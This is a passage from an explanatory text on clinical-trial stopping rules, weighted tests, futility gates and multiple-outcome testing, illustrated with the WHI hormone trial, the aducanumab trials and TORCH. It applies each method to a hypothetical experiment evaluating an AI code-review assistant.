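In the first two years, the hormone group had ten fewer cases than the placebo group, and in an unweighted test this difference offsets part of the later excess. A rough calculation from the table gives a z of −1.8 without weights and −2.6 with them. The statisticians, who had exact dates, got −2.92 for the weighted test on the same data.

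This gain is legitimate only because the designers chose the weights before the trial. The same method worked badly for heart disease, where they had expected the full effect after three years. The harm appeared in the first year, with 43 cases on hormones and 23 on placebo, and the weighted test gave little weight to those early cases. After another trial of the same pills reported early heart problems in 1998, the committee asked to see unweighted statistics too.

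The gate and the interval also used different error rates. The gate allowed a 5% error rate in the direction of harm, whereas a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. A nominal 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, would have run from about 1.04 to 1.53 and excluded "no difference" even without the weights.

The adjusted interval is stricter than the nominal one, which is calculated as if the trial had one outcome and one analysis. On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted interval extends about 3.5 standard errors to each side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Rossouw and colleagues write that breast cancer was exempt from the correction for multiple outcomes, yet its interval widened by the same factor as those for stroke and blood clots, which were not exempt. Using the benefit boundary's threshold of 2.68 instead would give an interval of roughly 0.92 to 1.73, which still includes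 1, so the basic reading would not change.

Anderson and colleagues regard the adjusted intervals as very conservative and suggest that the right answer lies between the two sets of intervals. They preferred to publish the unweighted analysis because it was easy to understand and did not depend on the failed assumption about heart disease. They concede that this choice left room for doubt about breast cancer, and that including the planned test in the results tables might have prevented that doubt.

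### The decision, the size of the harm and a few changed cases

Arguments about a close result tend to mix several questions. For this trial, it helps to ask separately whether the committee followed its rule, how much harm the pills did, and whether reclassifying a handful of cases would have changed the decision.

The committee followed its rule. The breast cancer statistic would also have passed the stricter threshold of 2.68 for benefit, so the decision did not depend on the looser limit for harm. It depended on two other choices. If the plan had grouped breast cancer with the seven other outcomes, its statistic of −3.19 would have narrowly missed the threshold of −3.25. If the plan had used unweighted tests throughout, breast cancer would have missed its threshold, and blood clots in the lungs would have missed theirs by 0.02. Another reasonable plan could therefore have let the trial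 continue for at least six more months. The committee had settled both points before the results favoured either side, so this does not make its decision wrong.

The rule also left room for judgement. When the threshold was crossed, the committee still had to weigh breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and clots against fewer fractures and possibly fewer colon cancers. If the trial had continued and the pills had cut heart disease, its main outcome, by 55% from then on, the chance of showing a benefit would still have been below 10%.

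A separate WHI trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, was stopped without any gate firing. In late 2003, its weighted statistic for stroke was −2.54, short of the threshold of −2.79. The committee could not agree on what to do, so the NHLBI set up another group to review the data and stopped the trial in February 2004, citing the higher risk of stroke and the lack of any benefit for the heart. The NHLBI may well have been right to stop, but it could not justify the decision by the trial's plan.

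Crossing the threshold did not show how large the harm was. Among 10,000 women taking the pills for a year, about 38 developed breast cancer, compared with 30 on placebo. The nominal interval for the difference runs from no extra cases to about 18. Across all outcomes in the global index, 19 more women per 10,000 had a serious event each year. The added risk to each woman was small, but the total harm was large because millions of women in the country took the drug. These figures may also understate the effect of taking the pills, because 42% of the hormone group stopped at some point. When Rossouw and colleagues excluded results from more than six months after a woman stopped taking her pills regularly, the hazard ratio for breast cancer rose to 1.49.

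For the third question, medical researchers often use the fragility index, the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. In the group with fewer events, the analyst changes non-events to events, one at a time, until the p-value reaches 0.05. The test is usually Fisher's exact test, which works directly on the counts.

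With 166 cases among 8,506 women on hormones and 124 among 8,102 on placebo, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.044. The test ignores the timing of the cases, so its result differs slightly from the published analysis. One more case on placebo would raise the p-value to 0.051, so the fragility index is 1. Two months earlier, when the counts were 160 and 116, the index was 5.

An index of 1 sounds alarming, but critics object that it mostly repeats the p-value and the sample size in another form. For rare events and groups of similar size, a good approximation is

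$$\text{fragility index} \approx (z - 1.96)\sqrt{D}$$

rounded up, where $D$ is the total number of events and $z$ is the value that corresponds to the p-value. With $D = 290$ and $z = 2.01$, this gives 1. A trial with the same p-value and a hundred times as many events would have an index of about 10, although its evidence against the null hypothesis would be no stronger. The index also gives no indication of how likely a misclassified case is, which is what a worried reader needs to know.

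Such errors were probably rare in the WHI trial. Local and central reviewers agreed on 98% of invasive breast cancers, which leaves about six disputed cases out of 290. The local reviewers did not know which pills the women were taking, so there is no obvious reason why their mistakes would favour one group.

The index of 1 also describes a test that the committee did not use. The weighted statistic was −2.92, and bringing it back inside the threshold would have taken roughly six extra placebo cases in the sixth year or later, or about ten in the fourth. The two months of extra data were a good check, because they added eight cases on placebo and only six on hormones, and the result still stayed beyond the threshold.

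### From one pill to every hormone product

In 2003, the FDA began adding boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, to all hormone products for menopause. The warnings covered patches, vaginal creams and oestrogen-only pills as well as the combination in the trial. Hormone use among women aged 52 to 64 fell from 38.5% in 2001–2002 to 4.5% in 2017–2020, according to survey figures that the Women's Health Initiative (2025) submitted to the FDA.

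The investigators had made narrower claims. They had tested one dose of one combination, and they warned in 2002 that the results might not apply to lower doses, other drugs or skin patches. They had also set out to study the prevention of chronic disease, not the relief of hot flashes. When the trial stopped, Jacques Rossouw, the programme's acting director, said that women taking the pills for short-term relief might reasonably continue.

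Later results supported some of this caution. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that oestrogen alone lowered the long-term rate of breast cancer, with a hazard ratio of 0.79, whereas the warning about breast cancer implied that it would raise the rate.

The harm from the combination persisted, however. Over the full 5.6 years of treatment, the hazard ratio for breast cancer was 1.24 and statistically significant. After 20 years, the women who had taken the combination still had 28% more breast cancer than the placebo group. Women who had never used hormones before the trial showed almost no increase at first, so critics had argued that the original finding depended on an unusually low rate in part of the placebo group. By 20 years, the women with no earlier hormone use had a hazard ratio of 1.21, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.40.

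In November 2025, the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings. Products that act on the whole body still carry the information about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere on their labels, and the oestrogen-only ones keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The agency's main argument was about age. Women in the trial were 63 on average, whereas American women reach menopause at about 51. Those who seek treatment for hot flashes are typically younger and healthier than the participants.

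That is a reasonable argument about who should worry. The WHI investigators take no position on the boxed warning, but they agree that the absolute risks are low for younger women. The relative increase in breast cancer, however, did not differ significantly by age. Women who joined the trial before 60 had a hazard ratio for breast cancer of 1.36 after 20 years.

Other arguments for the change are weaker. HHS, the US health department, described the original increase in breast cancer as "statistically non-significant", which is true of the unweighted analysis but omits the test the trial had planned. *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2025), by FDA commissioner Makary and three colleagues, makes the medical case and attributes the extra cancers to the pills' progestin, which doctors now seldom prescribe. That may be right, but the WHI investigators point out that nobody has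 tested the alternatives in similarly large trials.

Makary and colleagues also state that no clinical trial has found more breast cancer deaths among hormone users. The WHI's follow-up found 96% more at 11 years, a significant difference, although by 20 years the gap had narrowed and was no longer significant.

Nine former members of the trial's monitoring committee also criticised the FDA's procedure, objecting that every speaker on the agency's expert panel had favoured removing the warnings, as Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026) of the advocacy group Public Citizen report in *Outrage of the Month*. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026.

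### Reporting a gate that fires by one event

Oversight experiments will often produce results closer to the threshold than this, because serious failures are rare. Suppose the software company ships 2,000 code changes, half reviewed with the assistant and half without it. It plans one analysis and a harm gate with a 5% error rate. Engineers miss nine serious flaws with the assistant and two without it. If each of the 11 flaws were equally likely to occur in either group, nine or more would occur in the assistant group 3.3% of the time, so the gate fires. If engineers had missed eight flaws with the assistant instead of nine, the figure would be 5.5% and the gate would not fire.

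The company should first report the rule exactly as it stood before the data came in, the planned statistic, and the action that followed. It should then report the size of the harm separately. The assistant's group had 4.5 times as many serious flaws, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 43. As in the hormone trial, the interval includes "no difference" because it uses a stricter error rate than the gate. Without the gate result, readers may conclude from the interval that the company stopped for no reason. If they see only the gate result, they may believe that the assistant more than quadruples the risk.

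The report should also state that one different classification would have kept the gate from firing. A fragility index of 1 adds little to that on its own. A description of all 11 flaws would be more useful, including who judged them serious and whether the judges knew which group each came from. If the company wants a second opinion, it should give new reviewers every flaw from both groups, including those that just missed being serious, without revealing the group, because rechecking only the nine flaws that set off the gate can make the assistant look better but not worse.

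If that review downgrades one of the nine, the original stop was still correct, provided the plan allowed the gate to trigger on first classifications. The evidence would also have barely changed, since 3.3% and 5.5% are warnings of nearly the same strength. Restarting the experiment should be a new decision with its own plan. Flaws will keep surfacing in code that has already shipped, so the company should publish an updated count alongside the one that triggered the stop, whether it is higher or lower.

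Finally, the report should name the model version, the kind of code and the engineers involved. If nine flaws got past one team using one assistant, the company has good reason to withdraw that assistant from that work, but little reason to put the same warning on every assistant it might buy. The FDA generalized in this way when it extended its warning to vaginal creams, which the trial had never tested.

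## The aducanumab trials: a futility gate that later data contradicted

The propranolol and hormone trials stopped early because of effects that had already appeared in the data. A futility gate ends a trial because analysts forecast that it will probably fail, and the forecast depends on what they assume about results they don't have yet. In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after such a forecast. Seven months later, it announced that a larger set of data was positive and that it would ask the FDA to approve the drug (Bigica, 2019, *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*).

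Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers consider a cause of Alzheimer's disease. Two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, tested it in 1,638 and 1,647 people with early Alzheimer's (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022, *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*). In each trial, a third received a high dose, a third a low dose and a third a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, where higher scores are worse. The designers expected patients on placebo to worsen by two points and wanted 90% power to detect a drug effect of half a point.

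### Forecasting the end of a trial

The futility rule used conditional power, the chance that a trial would succeed given the data so far and an assumed effect for the remaining data. The committee would review the data after about half the patients had had time to reach week 78. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials, as the FDA (2021) explains in its review of the drug.

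Suppose that an experiment has collected a fraction $t$ of its information and has a z statistic of $Z_t$. Let $B_t = Z_t\sqrt{t}$, which is the running total from O'Brien and Fleming's method, rescaled so that it equals z at the end. Let $\theta$ be the average final z that the assumed effect would produce in a full-sized experiment. The remaining data will then add $\theta(1-t)$ to the running total on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-t}$. If the experiment needs a final z of 1.96 to succeed,

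$$\text{conditional power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{B_t + \theta(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

Everything in this formula comes from the data except $\theta$, which the analyst must choose. Suppose the software company plans 470 code changes per group, enough for 90% power if the assistant raises the catch rate by ten points. After 235 per group, engineers with the assistant have caught 151 flaws and those without it 141, a difference of 4.3 points (z = 0.95). To succeed, the assistant would need a lead of about eight points in the second half.

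If the true improvement is ten points, as the company hoped, $\theta$ is 3.24 and conditional power is 68%. If the second half of the trial repeats the first, $\theta$ is $Z_t/\sqrt{t} = 1.35$ and conditional power is 19%. With a limit of 20%, only the second assumption triggers the futility gate.

The next table shows how often each version of the gate would stop a useless assistant and one that really adds ten points. The last row uses a much lower limit.

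| Assumption about the second half | Gate fires below | Useless assistants stopped | Ten-point assistants stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hoped-for ten points | 20% | 36% | 0.4% |
| The current trend continues | 20% | 83% | 9% |
| The current trend continues | 1.5% | 62% | 2% |

A forecast from the current trend counts early luck twice, in the data already collected and in the projection. The second gate is therefore good at ending hopeless work, but it is also fairly likely to stop a good assistant that starts poorly. Power falls only from 90% to about 85%, because some of the good assistants it stops would have failed anyway.

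The biostatistician Scott Emerson argues that planners should choose a futility rule by such consequences, because people find conditional power hard to interpret. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) gives an example of a result halfway through a trial, with a conditional power of 65% under the planned effect and 1.5% under the current trend. That result lies exactly on the futility boundary Emerson often recommends. Biogen calculated conditional power from the current trend, so the equivalent limit for aducanumab would have been 1.5%, far below the 20% Biogen used.

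### How pooling hid a promising trial

Biogen based its forecast on the trend, which it estimated by pooling the two trials. For each trial, the analysts combined that trial's results so far with a future effect estimated from both trials. If two trials have the same true effect, pooling them cuts the standard error of the estimate by about 30%, so the forecast depends less on chance. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues explain that the company expected no large difference between trials with identical designs.

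By 26 December 2018, the cut-off date for the analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE but 15% more in ENGAGE. Averaged over the patients in the analysis, these effects nearly cancelled out, so the forecast for the rest of EMERGE was based on a drug effect close to zero.

When Budd Haeberlein and colleagues later repeated the calculation using each trial's own trend, conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, and the futility criteria would not have been met. Pooling mattered because conditional power depends heavily on the effect assumed for the rest of the trial. In a rough reconstruction, a conditional power of 59% halfway through a trial corresponds to a z of about 1.5. The same z gives a conditional power of about 10% if the drug is assumed to have no effect in the second half.

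Anyone with access to the unblinded results could see at the time that the two trials disagreed. By the same rough arithmetic, two trials with the same true effect would differ by 33 percentage points or more only about one time in 20. That is too weak to prove a real difference, but it makes the pooled forecast doubtful. A company that tests its assistant in two engineering teams could calculate conditional power with the teams' data pooled and with each team's data separate, and stop only if both methods give low results.

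### Patients at different doses

The forecast also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones. But in March 2017, Biogen had amended the protocol to raise the high dose from 6 to 10 mg per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, who made up about two-thirds of participants. Sites took around 18 months to adopt the change.

A patient had to start treatment by the end of June 2017 to reach week 78 by the cut-off date, so the interim analysis mainly covered patients who had enrolled before the amendment. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* cites Biogen's figures for the two trials together, in which 18% of patients who enrolled before the amendment received the full course of 14 doses at 10 mg, compared with 49% of those who enrolled after it. EMERGE started slightly later than ENGAGE and enrolled more of its patients after the amendment. *Disease-modifying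 treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 29% of EMERGE's patients received full dosing, compared with 22% of ENGAGE's.

If aducanumab did nothing, a higher dose would also do nothing, and the forecast would still hold. But if the drug worked better at higher doses, as Biogen believed, the early patients' results would understate its effect. Emerson would have dropped the futility analysis once Biogen changed the dose. That seems right for these trials, because the forecast was least reliable in the case where stopping would be a mistake.

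### Binding and non-binding rules

The committee recommended stopping, and Biogen announced the end of both trials on 21 March 2019. But the stopping rule was non-binding, so the trials could have continued without raising their false-positive rate. The plan also allowed the committee to consider data besides conditional power.

Under a binding rule, the team must stop if the trial fails the gate. This stops some trials of useless treatments that would have succeeded by luck at the end, so the final threshold can be lower. For example, the company's second gate stops the trial at the halfway point if z is below about 0.97. If the company always obeys it, the one-sided false-positive rate falls from 2.5% to about 2%. The company could then lower its final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.86, which would bring the rate back to 2.5%. But if it lowered the threshold and then ignored the gate, the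 rate would be about 3.1%.

With a non-binding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, so the false-positive rate is at most 2.5% whether or not the team follows the rule. This slightly reduces power.

The FDA's draft E20 guideline generally recommends non-binding futility rules, noting that the decision to stop is rarely mechanical and may need to account for safety or other outcomes. An AI team has another reason to use non-binding rules, since someone may find a grading error or a broken log after a result triggers a stop. Under a binding rule, the team would then have to either act on a faulty result or invalidate its error rate by continuing.

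A non-binding rule still needs a written condition and a named person or group who may override it, and the team should record the reason for any override. Otherwise, a manager who likes the project can continue it indefinitely, which defeats the purpose of the gate even though the false-positive rate stays the same.

### Data that arrive after the gate fires

Twelve weeks passed between the cut-off date and the announcement. During that time, patients continued to receive infusions and assessments, and neither they nor the doctors knew who was on the drug. The interim analysis also left out patients who had not yet had time to reach week 78, though many had completed earlier assessments. The FDA notes that the statistical plan did not mention this exclusion.

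The final dataset included the new assessments and the omitted patients, up to the day before the announcement. It contained 65.2% more observations than the futility dataset.

| Difference from placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| High dose at the interim analysis | −18% | +15% |
| High dose in the final data | −0.39 points (−22%), p = 0.012 | +0.03 points (+2%), p = 0.83 |
| Low dose in the final data | −0.26 points (−15%), p = 0.09 | −0.18 points (−12%), p = 0.23 |

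EMERGE had met its main outcome for the high dose, and ENGAGE had not. In June 2019, Biogen and the FDA agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. By then, all dosing in the two trials had stopped. EVOLVE, a smaller trial of how to manage the drug's side effects, also ended in July because of the same futility analysis, according to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease*.

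Emerson would have included patients with partial follow-up in the interim analysis and examined the late data before acting on the result. Biogen could have done both in March 2019. The FDA had no part in the futility decision, so Biogen could also have taken a few more weeks to decide without asking anyone's permission, though patients would have kept receiving infusions of a drug that seemed not to work.

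E20 advises trials that stop for benefit to report results with and without the late data, and the advice makes as much sense for trials that stop for futility. If the two analyses disagree, the cause may be luck, a change in the patients or a change in the treatment.

Under the guideline, sponsors should also consider whether results differ between the stages of a trial and whether its conduct changed after an interim analysis. Comparing results between stages is easy, but it can miss large differences. If the software company replaces the assistant's model halfway through its 470 changes per group, the estimated improvement in each half has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so it has to exceed 12 points to be statistically significant. If the old model added nothing and the new one added ten points, the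 comparison would usually fail to detect the change. A team therefore cannot conclude from a non-significant difference that the system worked equally well throughout.

### Could one positive trial be enough?

The futility stop did not invalidate EMERGE's p-value, because Biogen had collected the data under blind conditions and analyzed them as planned, and the interim look had given the trial no extra chance to succeed. The high dose also did better than placebo on all three secondary outcomes, with p-values of 0.049, 0.010 and 0.0006. The FDA's clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, found the trial "exceptionally persuasive" and recommended approval.

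The main argument against relying on EMERGE was the result of ENGAGE, because a positive trial is weaker evidence when it is the better of two. If a drug has no effect, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of two trials will show a benefit at the usual significance threshold, and a 0.06% chance that both will. A simple weighted average of the two published high-dose effects is −0.17 points, with a p-value of about 0.11, so the drug may have had a small benefit or none.

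Biogen and the FDA's reviewers therefore looked for reasons ENGAGE had failed. Nine patients in its high-dose group had declined unusually fast, compared with four or five in every other group. Without the fast decliners, the high-dose result changed from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better, still far below EMERGE's 22%. Patients who had the opportunity to receive all 14 full doses did similarly well in both trials.

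The analysts worked out these plausible explanations after seeing the results. The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, pointed out that the low dose had done better than the high dose in ENGAGE, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients needed more of the drug. People without the gene variant had been assigned the full 10 mg from the start, yet they seemed to benefit less than carriers. Massie recommended against approval. Emerson objected to removing the fast decliners and to comparing patients by what happened after randomisation, such as how much of the drug they took.

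The small size of the effect also mattered, because a difference of 0.39 on an 18-point scale might be too small for a patient to notice. Brain swelling showed up on scans in 35% of patients on the full dose, compared with 3% on placebo, though most patients with swelling had no symptoms.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, considered independently of ENGAGE, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. Asked whether the trial could serve as the primary evidence given the other evidence available, ten said no and one was uncertain. Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that some members also objected to how the agency had framed its questions, and to a joint briefing document in which they could not easily separate the FDA's views from Biogen's.

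The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 anyway, on different grounds. Both trials had shown that the drug removed amyloid plaques, and the agency judged this "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Accelerated approval allows a decision on that basis if the company then runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The director of the FDA's biostatistics office dissented, finding too little evidence for any kind of approval.

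The agency acknowledges in its review that rescuing a failed trial in this way is usually inappropriate, but argues that aducanumab was different because one trial had shown a clinical benefit and amyloid is central to the disease. However, the advisers had doubted the link between removing plaques and helping patients, and choosing a different outcome did not resolve the conflict between the trials.

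Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and halved the price within months. Emerson notes that in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. No trial has therefore settled whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was closer to the truth. Emerson estimates that the final dataset held 75% of the information Biogen had planned to collect, so letting both trials finish would have provided about a third more.

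### When an AI experiment looks unpromising

The same mistake is easy to make in an oversight experiment, because engineers can review code faster than graders can score the results. Suppose the software company's futility gate fires at 235 changes per group, with a conditional power of 19%. Engineers have already reviewed another 90 changes per group that graders have not yet scored. The scores later show that, in these additional changes, engineers caught 64 flaws with the assistant and 52 without it. The overall difference rises from 4.3 to 6.8 percentage points, and conditional power, again projected from the current trend, to about 63%.

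Chance alone could explain a change this large, since the difference in a batch of 90 per group has a standard error of about seven points. The company should therefore decide in advance that a futility gate first pauses new work. The graders then score everything that engineers have already reviewed, without knowing which group it came from, and the analyst repeats the conditional power calculation once. If conditional power is still below the limit, the experiment ends. Otherwise, it resumes with the same final sample size and threshold. Since the gate is non-binding, this procedure does not raise the false-positive rate.

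A pause disrupts a software experiment much less than a drug trial, provided that the company can still run the same model version when it resumes. The data monitoring committee should keep the reason for the pause confidential, so that engineers don't start ignoring the assistant's warnings.

Early results may also differ from later ones. Graders can quickly confirm that an engineer caught an obvious flaw, but they may need days to agree about a subtle one. If the assistant helps mainly with subtle flaws, analyzing only the finished scores will underestimate its benefit. The analyst can avoid this by including only batches in which the graders have scored every change. For flaws that surface after the code ships, each change should be in use for the same number of weeks before the analyst counts it.

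If the system changes, the team has to decide how to use the old data before it looks at the results by version. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model after 150 changes per group. By the look at 235 per group, almost two-thirds of the evidence would come from the old model, so a forecast based on it would be a poor guide to the remaining changes. The company could cancel that look, as Emerson suggested for aducanumab, or postpone it until enough results from the new model are in. It should keep assigning changes to both groups at random throughout, so that it can compare each version with engineers who worked without the assistant in the same weeks.

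The company can legitimately count only the new model's results towards the gate if it wrote down that rule when it replaced the old model. Otherwise, after seeing a poor overall result, it may well be tempted to blame the old model's failures and count only the new model's successes. Those successes are a reason to run another experiment with the new model, but the company has not passed the gate.

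## The TORCH trial: a narrow miss and the tests behind it

EMERGE met its main outcome, so its good results on three secondary outcomes could strengthen Biogen's case. TORCH, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, had even stronger secondary results, but it narrowly missed statistical significance on its main outcome, with a p-value of 0.052.

*Salmeterol and Fluticasone Propionate and Survival in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Calverley, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) reports on the TORCH trial of 6,112 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways and mostly affects smokers. For three years, each patient took one of four treatments: salmeterol, which opens the airways; fluticasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation; both drugs in one inhaler; or a placebo. The main outcome was death from any cause, and the main comparison was between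 the combined inhaler and placebo. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which sold the combination as Advair, paid for the trial.

### What two interim looks cost

By the end of the trial, 193 of 1,533 patients on the combination had died (12.6%), compared with 231 of 1,524 on placebo (15.2%). A monitoring committee had already tested for a difference in deaths twice, after 358 and 680 of the eventual 875 deaths across all four groups.

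| Combination compared with placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the interim looks | 0.820 | 0.677 to 0.993 | 0.04 |
| Adjusted for the interim looks | 0.825 | 0.681 to 1.002 | 0.052 |

Adjusting for the interim analyses therefore raised the p-value by about 0.01, enough to push it above the significance threshold. With one fewer death in the combination group, it would probably have stayed below.

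Calverley and colleagues blame the timing of the second look in particular. It came when 78% of the deaths had happened, so stopping there would have saved little, but it still raised the threshold at the end. The choice of stopping rule mattered too. The unadjusted figures correspond to a z of about 2.03, which would have passed the Haybittle-Peto rule's final threshold of 1.96 but missed Pocock's 2.29. By a rough calculation, an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would have set the final threshold at about 2.02, almost equal to the observed z. TORCH used a different method, from the statistician John Whitehead, and the investigators kept to it.

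### Strong results behind a closed gate

Patients on the combination had 25% fewer flare-ups than patients on placebo. They also had better lung function and better scores on a questionnaire about daily life. None of these results could make the trial a success, which seems odd because all three p-values were below 0.001.

The problem is that the plan had used the whole 5% alpha on deaths. Suppose the makers of a drug that does nothing test deaths at 5% and, if that test fails, divide another 5% among the other outcomes. Their chance of at least one false claim is then up to 5% plus 5% of the remaining 95%, or 9.75%. Correcting the later tests cannot undo this, because the makers have already had one chance to succeed. FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) therefore treats secondary results as interpretable only after a trial has shown an effect on its main outcome.

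The flare-up result is still strong evidence that the treatment reduces flare-ups, since its p-value was below 0.001 and earlier trials had found the same benefit. But a treatment can relieve symptoms without prolonging life, as Calverley and colleagues acknowledge. An unplanned finding of harm can also be important. Pneumonia affected 19.6% of patients on the combination and 12.3% on placebo, and it would have been reckless to ignore that difference just because the result for deaths had missed its threshold.

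GSK met the same obstacle with Trelegy, an inhaler containing three drugs. It wanted to claim that Trelegy reduced deaths, based on the IMPACT trial, whose main outcome was flare-ups. *Fixed Triple Therapy in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease and Survival* (Vestbo, 2020) points out that IMPACT had listed mortality only among its "other" outcomes. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against the claim, according to Healio's *FDA advisory panel does not back mortality risk-reduction update to Trelegy Ellipta* (2020).

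### Testing several outcomes in order

A team that wants to make several claims can use gatekeeping, which means testing outcomes in an order or structure set in advance, so that a failure blocks the later tests. In the simplest version, the fixed sequence, the software company might test serious misses first, then the overall detection rate, then reviewer time, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the assistant passes the tests for serious misses and detection but fails the one for reviewer time.

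The company does not have to divide its alpha among the outcomes, because the first false positive can only occur at the earliest outcome that the assistant does not affect. The experiment reaches later outcomes only if it passes that one by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Further mistakes do not raise the chance of making at least one.

The drawback is that once one outcome fails its test, no later outcome can be declared significant. The FDA gives the example of a trial whose first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has 0.001. The second result does not count as significant, although it would have if the team had planned to split its alpha equally between the two outcomes.

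A parallel structure is less strict. It divides outcomes into groups and allows testing of the next group when at least one outcome in the current group succeeds. If the company has two main outcomes, missed security flaws and missed crashes, it can test each at 2.5%. With p-values of 0.012 and 0.20, only security passes. Its 2.5% carries over to the next group, detection and reviewer time, while the 2.5% assigned to crashes is lost.

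Within that group, the company can use Holm's method, which compares the smaller p-value with half the available alpha and, if that test passes, compares the larger p-value with the full alpha. If the p-values are 0.010 for detection and 0.040 for reviewer time, detection passes at 1.25% and reviewer time fails at 2.5%. A serial structure requires every outcome in a group to pass before testing moves to the next group, so the failure on crashes would have prevented both tests.

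### Alpha that moves along arrows

In 2009, Frank Bretz and colleagues published a graphical method that covers all these structures. Each outcome is a point with a starting share of alpha, and arrows connect the points. When an outcome passes, the analyst removes it and divides its alpha among the outcomes its arrows point to. The weight on each arrow is the fraction of that alpha sent along it.

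The company could use this to insure itself against a failure on serious misses:

| Outcome | Starting alpha | Where its alpha goes if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misses | 4% | All to detection |
| Detection | 1% | Half to serious misses, half to reviewer time |
| Reviewer time | 0% | All to serious misses |

If the p-values are 0.060 for serious misses, 0.004 for detection and 0.003 for time, detection passes at 1%, which raises the alpha for serious misses to 4.5% and for time to 0.5%. Time then passes too, and its 0.5% moves to serious misses, which still fail at the full 5%. A fixed sequence starting with serious misses would pass none of the three outcomes.

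In general, if $\alpha_i$ is the alpha at outcome $i$ and $g_{ij}$ is the weight on the arrow from $i$ to $j$, a success on $i$ changes the rest of the graph to

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \alpha_i\,g_{ij}, \qquad g_{jk} \leftarrow \frac{g_{jk} + g_{ji}\,g_{ik}}{1 - g_{ji}\,g_{ij}}$$

The second formula reconnects arrows that ran through $i$. After detection passes, for example, the arrow from serious misses to reviewer time gets a weight of $(0 + 1 \times 0.5)/(1 - 1 \times 0.5) = 1$, so all the alpha that would have gone to detection now goes to reviewer time.

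Bretz and colleagues proved that the overall false-positive rate stays within alpha and that the analyst can process the successes in any order, as *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024) explains.

That protection can make outcomes harder to pass, though. With p-values of 0.045, 0.030 and 0.020, all three outcomes pass under a fixed sequence, but none pass under this graph, because its thresholds were 0.04 for serious misses and 0.01 for detection.

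In *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials*, Spiers, Grayling and colleagues (2026) address how to choose the starting shares and the arrows. They ask the trial team to put a value on every combination of successes and then search for the graph with the highest expected value. In their example of an osteoporosis drug, preventing spinal fractures is worth 0.667, preventing hip fractures adds 0.222 and improving bone density adds 0.111. But the total is zero if the drug fails on spinal fractures, because regulators would not approve it.

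When one outcome is indispensable in this way, the best graph that starts with all the alpha on that outcome does at least as well as any other. A company that will not open stage two unless engineers miss fewer serious flaws therefore can't do better than to start with all its alpha on that outcome. Reserving 1% for detection could earn the company a publishable finding, but it made stage two harder to open.

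### All gates or any gate

Whether the company has to divide alpha depends on whether the assistant has to succeed on both the security and crash outcomes or only on one. The table assumes two independent outcomes, each with 80% power when tested alone at 5%.

| Rule for passing | Alpha for each outcome | Chance of passing if neither effect is real | Chance of passing if both are real |
|---|---|---|---|
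| Both must succeed | 5% | 0.25% | 64% |
| Either is enough, alpha undivided | 5% | 9.8% | 96% |
| Either is enough, alpha divided | 2.5% | 4.9% | 92% |

If the assistant must succeed on both outcomes, it has only one way to pass, so each test can use the full 5%. The chance of wrongly passing can be much higher than the 0.25% in the table. In the worst case, the assistant greatly reduces security flaws but does nothing about crashes. It will almost always pass on security, so its chance of passing both tests is close to 5%. For this reason, the FDA rejects proposals to raise alpha to 6% or 7% for each outcome to make up for the lost power.

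The proper remedy is to collect more data. Raising power from 80% to 90% for each outcome takes about a third more observations and gives an 81% chance of passing both. With three required outcomes at 80% power each, the chance of passing all of them is only 51%. The loss of power is smaller when outcomes tend to succeed or fail together, but a team that keeps adding conditions to a pass gate to be safe may end up with one that good systems rarely pass.

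If either outcome is enough to pass, the company has to divide alpha between them, as the hormone trial's statisticians did for seven of their outcomes. In the table, dividing alpha lowers a useful assistant's chance of passing only from 96% to 92%.

### Was 0.052 a failure?

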